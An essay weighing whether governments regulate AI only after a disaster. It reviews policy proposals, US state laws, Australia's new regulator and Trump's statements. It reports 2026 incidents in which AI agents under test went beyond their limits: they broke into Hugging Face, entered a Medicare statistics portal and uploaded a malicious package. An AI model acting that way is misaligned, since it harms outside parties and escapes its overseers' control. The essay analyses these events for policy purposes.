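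In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes rules modelled on those for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing an advanced AI system, a company would write a "national security case" setting out evidence that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat. Anything that later weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident. For example, a company might claim that its system could not help an amateur attack critical infrastructure. If it then found someone using the system to plan an attack on an electricity substation, it would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours, even if the attack never happened.

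The agency would co-ordinate the emergency response, investigate the cause and, if necessary, order every relevant company to improve its safeguards. This last power matters most for the executive's argument, because the agency could change the rules for all companies after an accident at one. Ortega acknowledges that companies would have a reason to claim as little as possible, and suggests that the agency could review the documents before release. The proposal still falls short of licensing, since companies would not generally need the agency's permission to release a system.

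Barnett and Scher (2025) are more ambitious in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to lead to human extinction by default, and they want an eventual worldwide halt to the most dangerous AI development. Most governments don't agree, so the pair ask them to start by building an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means that would make a halt possible. Governments would need to know where the specialised chips are, who could order a shutdown, and how to check that other countries were complying. Barnett and Scher ask, for instance, whether a US president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow would have the legal power to do it.

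Barnett and Scher also want emergency plans for warning shots, partly because people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence of danger. A government could deal with the immediate harm and patch only the particular fault. They want it to decide beforehand how an emergency should lead to lasting changes in the way it governs AI.

Governments may have less time to regulate after an AI disaster than they had after Chernobyl. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that if AI systems take over AI research, progress could become so fast that governments have little time to adapt, and it recommends preparing emergency plans in advance. At that pace, a treaty process like the one that produced the Convention on Nuclear Safety would be far too slow.

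Some preparation already has political support. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a meeting of China's Politburo that the country should set up systems for monitoring AI, warning of risks early and responding to emergencies, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). An international Off Switch would require much more of governments, and Barnett and Scher think persuading the people in charge to build one is the hardest part.

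## How the events of 2026 bear on the prediction

Several governments have made or promised binding rules on AI without a disaster like Chernobyl. The executive's prediction has therefore failed if any binding rule counts as regulation, but it has held so far if regulation means what Russell means by it.

### What Russell would count as regulation

As Koch reports it in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Russell's proof-of-safety rule would require developers to prove that a system is safe before deploying it. Russell has also called for a stricter limit, which would apply before a system is built. Whitworth notes that in October 2025 Russell signed a letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, until it could be done safely.

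In the two best-documented incidents of 2026, OpenAI was running the agents internally, without the full safeguards of its public products. A rule that applied only at release would probably not have covered either one.

In Whitworth's article, Russell widened his limit on the risk of extinction to a range, from one in 100 million down to one in a billion. The executives' estimates in the article range from 10%, by Google's Sundar Pichai, to 25%, by Amodei. Pichai's estimate is 10 million times the higher limit of one in 100 million.

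| Estimated risk | Limit of one in 100 million | Limit of one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 million times too high | 100 million times too high |
| 25% | 25 million times too high | 250 million times too high |

Even the smallest number in the table is ten times the top of the range Russell gave Whitworth, "100,000 to a million times". He may have converted the executives' estimates into yearly rates. A 10% risk spread evenly over a century is 0.1% a year, which is 100,000 times the looser limit and a million times the stricter one. Or he may have divided by the chance of a meltdown instead of the chance of extinction. He has used both one in a million and one in ten million for nuclear plants, and 10% is 100,000 times the first and a million times the second. The discrepancy makes little difference to policy, because no company can yet show that its systems meet any of these limits.

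Like Russell, a former safety lead at OpenAI wants nuclear-style rules for AI. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) reports that the former lead called for them in October 2026 and wanted "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before a company releases an advanced model.

### The hacking incidents and what governments did

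On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. The models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained what OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as limited private data. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world.

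The break-in prompted new calls for curbs on AI, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026), but no new American law appears to have resulted. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, didn't ask for a law in his statement. He said AI safety would be solved "in the open, collaboratively", with broad access to AI for everyone defending a computer system, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

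Anthropic then disclosed four incidents of its own between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company explained that its Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Nobody appears to have reported deaths or large losses from these intrusions, and no rule seems to have followed from them alone.

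The incident that prompted a government to act happened in June but became public only in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords.

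OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but did not tell the Australian agency in charge of Medicare until 10 September, 83 days after it happened. It emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff noticed the message the next afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for taking too long (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). By 25 September the government was considering mandatory reporting of such breaches in laws that would start in 2027 (The Straits Times, *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system*, 2026). In October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament and described new safeguards (White, *OpenAI outlines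 updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

On 10 November Albanese announced a new AI regulator. The companies building the most advanced AI will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep them secure throughout development and use, and quickly report incidents to the government, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The regulator will be able to impose significant penalties.

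The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it commissioned after the breach. They include a proposed criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their AI models from doing harm (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

Australia's response is the best evidence so far against the executive's prediction. Albanese called the direct effects of the breach "minor", yet he announced a regulator two months after OpenAI's email, reasoning that a similar incident elsewhere could be more serious. The executive had expected governments not to reason this way until thousands of people had died. The breach was not the only cause of the announcement. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) links the measures to wider unease about hacking incidents at companies such as OpenAI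 and Anthropic, and Information Age says the breach gave the government "more fuel" for AI legislation, which suggests that ministers were already considering it.

This has limited significance. Parliament has yet to pass the legislation, and neither Xinhua nor Information Age mentions any requirement for a company to get the regulator's approval before releasing a model. Australia also isn't home to any leading AI company. It can set conditions for those that operate there, but that would hardly end a race between firms in the United States and China.

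### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois passed laws regulating AI developers before any of these incidents became public. On 15 July 2026, Latham & Watkins compared the three laws in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems the following day.

California enacted its AI law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The Trajectory had released its conversation with Russell 17 days earlier. When Russell told Bartlett in December that governments "won't do it", one of the most important states for the AI industry had already acted. Unless the executive was wrong, he must have meant national governments or much stronger rules.

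The text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), shows that the legislators were acting on warnings. They cited concern that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. But they acknowledged that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law largely made existing practice compulsory.

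| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Proof of safety before release | No | No | No |

These duties fall mainly on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. California's law has been in force since January 2026 and New York's takes effect in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

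Under the California and Illinois laws, a large developer writes its own framework, including the thresholds at which it would consider a model dangerous. It must then follow that framework and publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a model, but nobody has to approve the summary. In California, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. That is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that the rules for large developers cover.

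Illinois went furthest of the three states and is the only one to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements for its framework and reports, not whether the model is safe.

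From January 2027, the Illinois law bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating an advanced model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. The statement covers matters such as the company's names, its offices and who owns 5% or more of it. Latham & Watkins treat this as registration. It is not a licence in Russell's sense, which would require evidence about the risk from the model.

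The state laws are in one respect more demanding than the executive's view of politicians would suggest, because they aim to prevent disasters much smaller than Chernobyl. California and Illinois define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Chernobyl Forum projected up to 4,000 deaths, which is 80 times the 50-person threshold.

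The reporting rules are much narrower. In both states, a company generally has to report an incident only if it involves death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California's law was already in force in June, but the Medicare breach probably met neither condition, so OpenAI probably didn't have to report it under that law. However, both laws require large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A licence that applied only at release would not cover those risks.

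### The American and Chinese governments

The prediction has held up best for the US federal government, which has power over most of the leading AI companies. Whitworth wrote in December 2025 that President Trump had blocked states from regulating AI. The Illinois law shows that the block was incomplete, but there is still no equivalent federal law.

In the autumn of 2026, Trump's statements moved towards accepting that AI is dangerous, but not very far towards regulation. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Three weeks later he announced an AI task force led by the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In early November he said, "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United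 States far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).

Trump's most recent statement on the subject was less encouraging for Russell. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The guardrails he doesn't mind are presumably light. He said this four months after the Hugging Face incident, so at least one government has seen a warning shot and declined to regulate strictly. This is what the executive expected, but it doesn't show that a larger disaster would change Trump's mind.

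Russell told Whitworth that the United States was "to some extent" the "odd one out", because other countries were recognising that everyone loses if AI becomes uncontrollable. He pointed out that developers in China must submit their AI systems to rigorous government testing. By his account, one of the two most important governments had therefore introduced compulsory testing without a Chernobyl-scale disaster. However, China's tests have largely concerned what chatbots are allowed to say, and passing them falls far short of proving that the chance of extinction is below one in 100 million.

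### Reactions to the idea of an AI Chernobyl

Four commentators took up the theme in 2026, but only Gardels was clearly responding to Russell's story. He retells it in a Noema essay, subtitled "Waiting for a disaster to save us", written after the Hugging Face break-in, which he says turned a theoretical worry into a real one. He gives no argument that governments will act without a disaster.

Another of Russell's ideas in the essay makes the executive's plan look worse. Russell distinguishes the point when people lose control of AI from an earlier point, when the time left before then becomes shorter than the time needed to learn how to control it. He says most of the people he talks to think the earlier point has passed. If loss of control were five years away and a solution fifteen, reporting rules and audits adopted after a disaster would still leave a gap of ten years. To close it, governments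 would have to slow or stop development for a decade, so the disaster would have to lead to much stronger regulation than any they adopted in 2026.

Gardels's title, *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, goes further than his quotation from Russell, who says only that many people think the earlier point has passed. The Hugging Face incident was also not a loss of control in the executive's sense, because OpenAI was able to stop the agents once it noticed them.

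Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel prize-winning AI pioneer, told The Guardian in November 2026 that "either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl", and that this "may be enough to make people really pay attention". Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*, explains that Hinton meant an AI-powered attack on the energy supply, causing a "massive brownout" that brings down power grids or the world financial system for a long time. Hinton thought people could recover from it. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, reports that he repeated the warning on Channel 4 News later that month.

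Hinton doesn't appear to have been replying to Russell, but his forecast is close to the executive's and in one way gloomier. He said only that the disaster "may be enough" to wake up "world leaders other than Trump". If he is right about Trump, a disaster in the next two years could bring regulation in many countries and still leave the American companies racing. It would then lack the benefit that made the executive consider it the best case.

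In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion article published in October 2026, Bhardwaj suggests that AI companies could avoid the disaster by starting to regulate themselves before an accident destroys their credibility. He describes the companies as hostages of one another, since one company's recklessness can push the others to follow, and he offers the nuclear industry as a model for self-regulation. He still considers government regulation essential, but his proposal challenges the executive's assumption that only governments can stop the race.

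The nuclear precedent is awkward for Bhardwaj because the industry learned from disasters, setting up its self-policing bodies only after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Nuclear operators also weren't in a winner-takes-all race like the one Tan describes. Bhardwaj could fairly answer that AI companies can learn from the nuclear industry's experience and needn't repeat it.

The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport is the most sceptical of the four. His *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* responds to Anthropic employees who had warned that AI could kill billions of people, and it doesn't mention Russell. Newport argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligent AI and that making today's language models larger won't be nearly enough. But he thinks people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning the race become careless about the damage they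 do on the way. He compares OpenAI's tests before the Hugging Face break-in to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one wins a navigation challenge. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", and he wants outside intervention because he doesn't trust the companies to reform themselves.

If Newport is right, the executive's ranking no longer holds, because there would be no loss of control for a Chernobyl-scale disaster to avert. Newport's case for intervention would still hold, because it rests on harm that has already happened. His confidence about the technology is harder to defend after the progress of 2026. One reader replied on his site that the best models had gone from under 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult reasoning test, to solving it completely by September.

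Russell's view of language models was once closer to Newport's than his warnings might suggest. He told Whitworth in December 2025 that they "may have reached pretty much the plateau" and doubted that they would lead to AGI. By July 2026 he was describing newer reasoning models as having "no formal limits" in principle. In the December interview he also gave a 75% chance that the AI investment bubble would burst, and hoped this would give the world "a decade of respite" to develop safer systems. The executive's two possibilities don't include a financial crash, which could slow the race without either a Chernobyl-scale disaster or a new law. In late November 2026, Kennedy was still writing that the bubble might burst.
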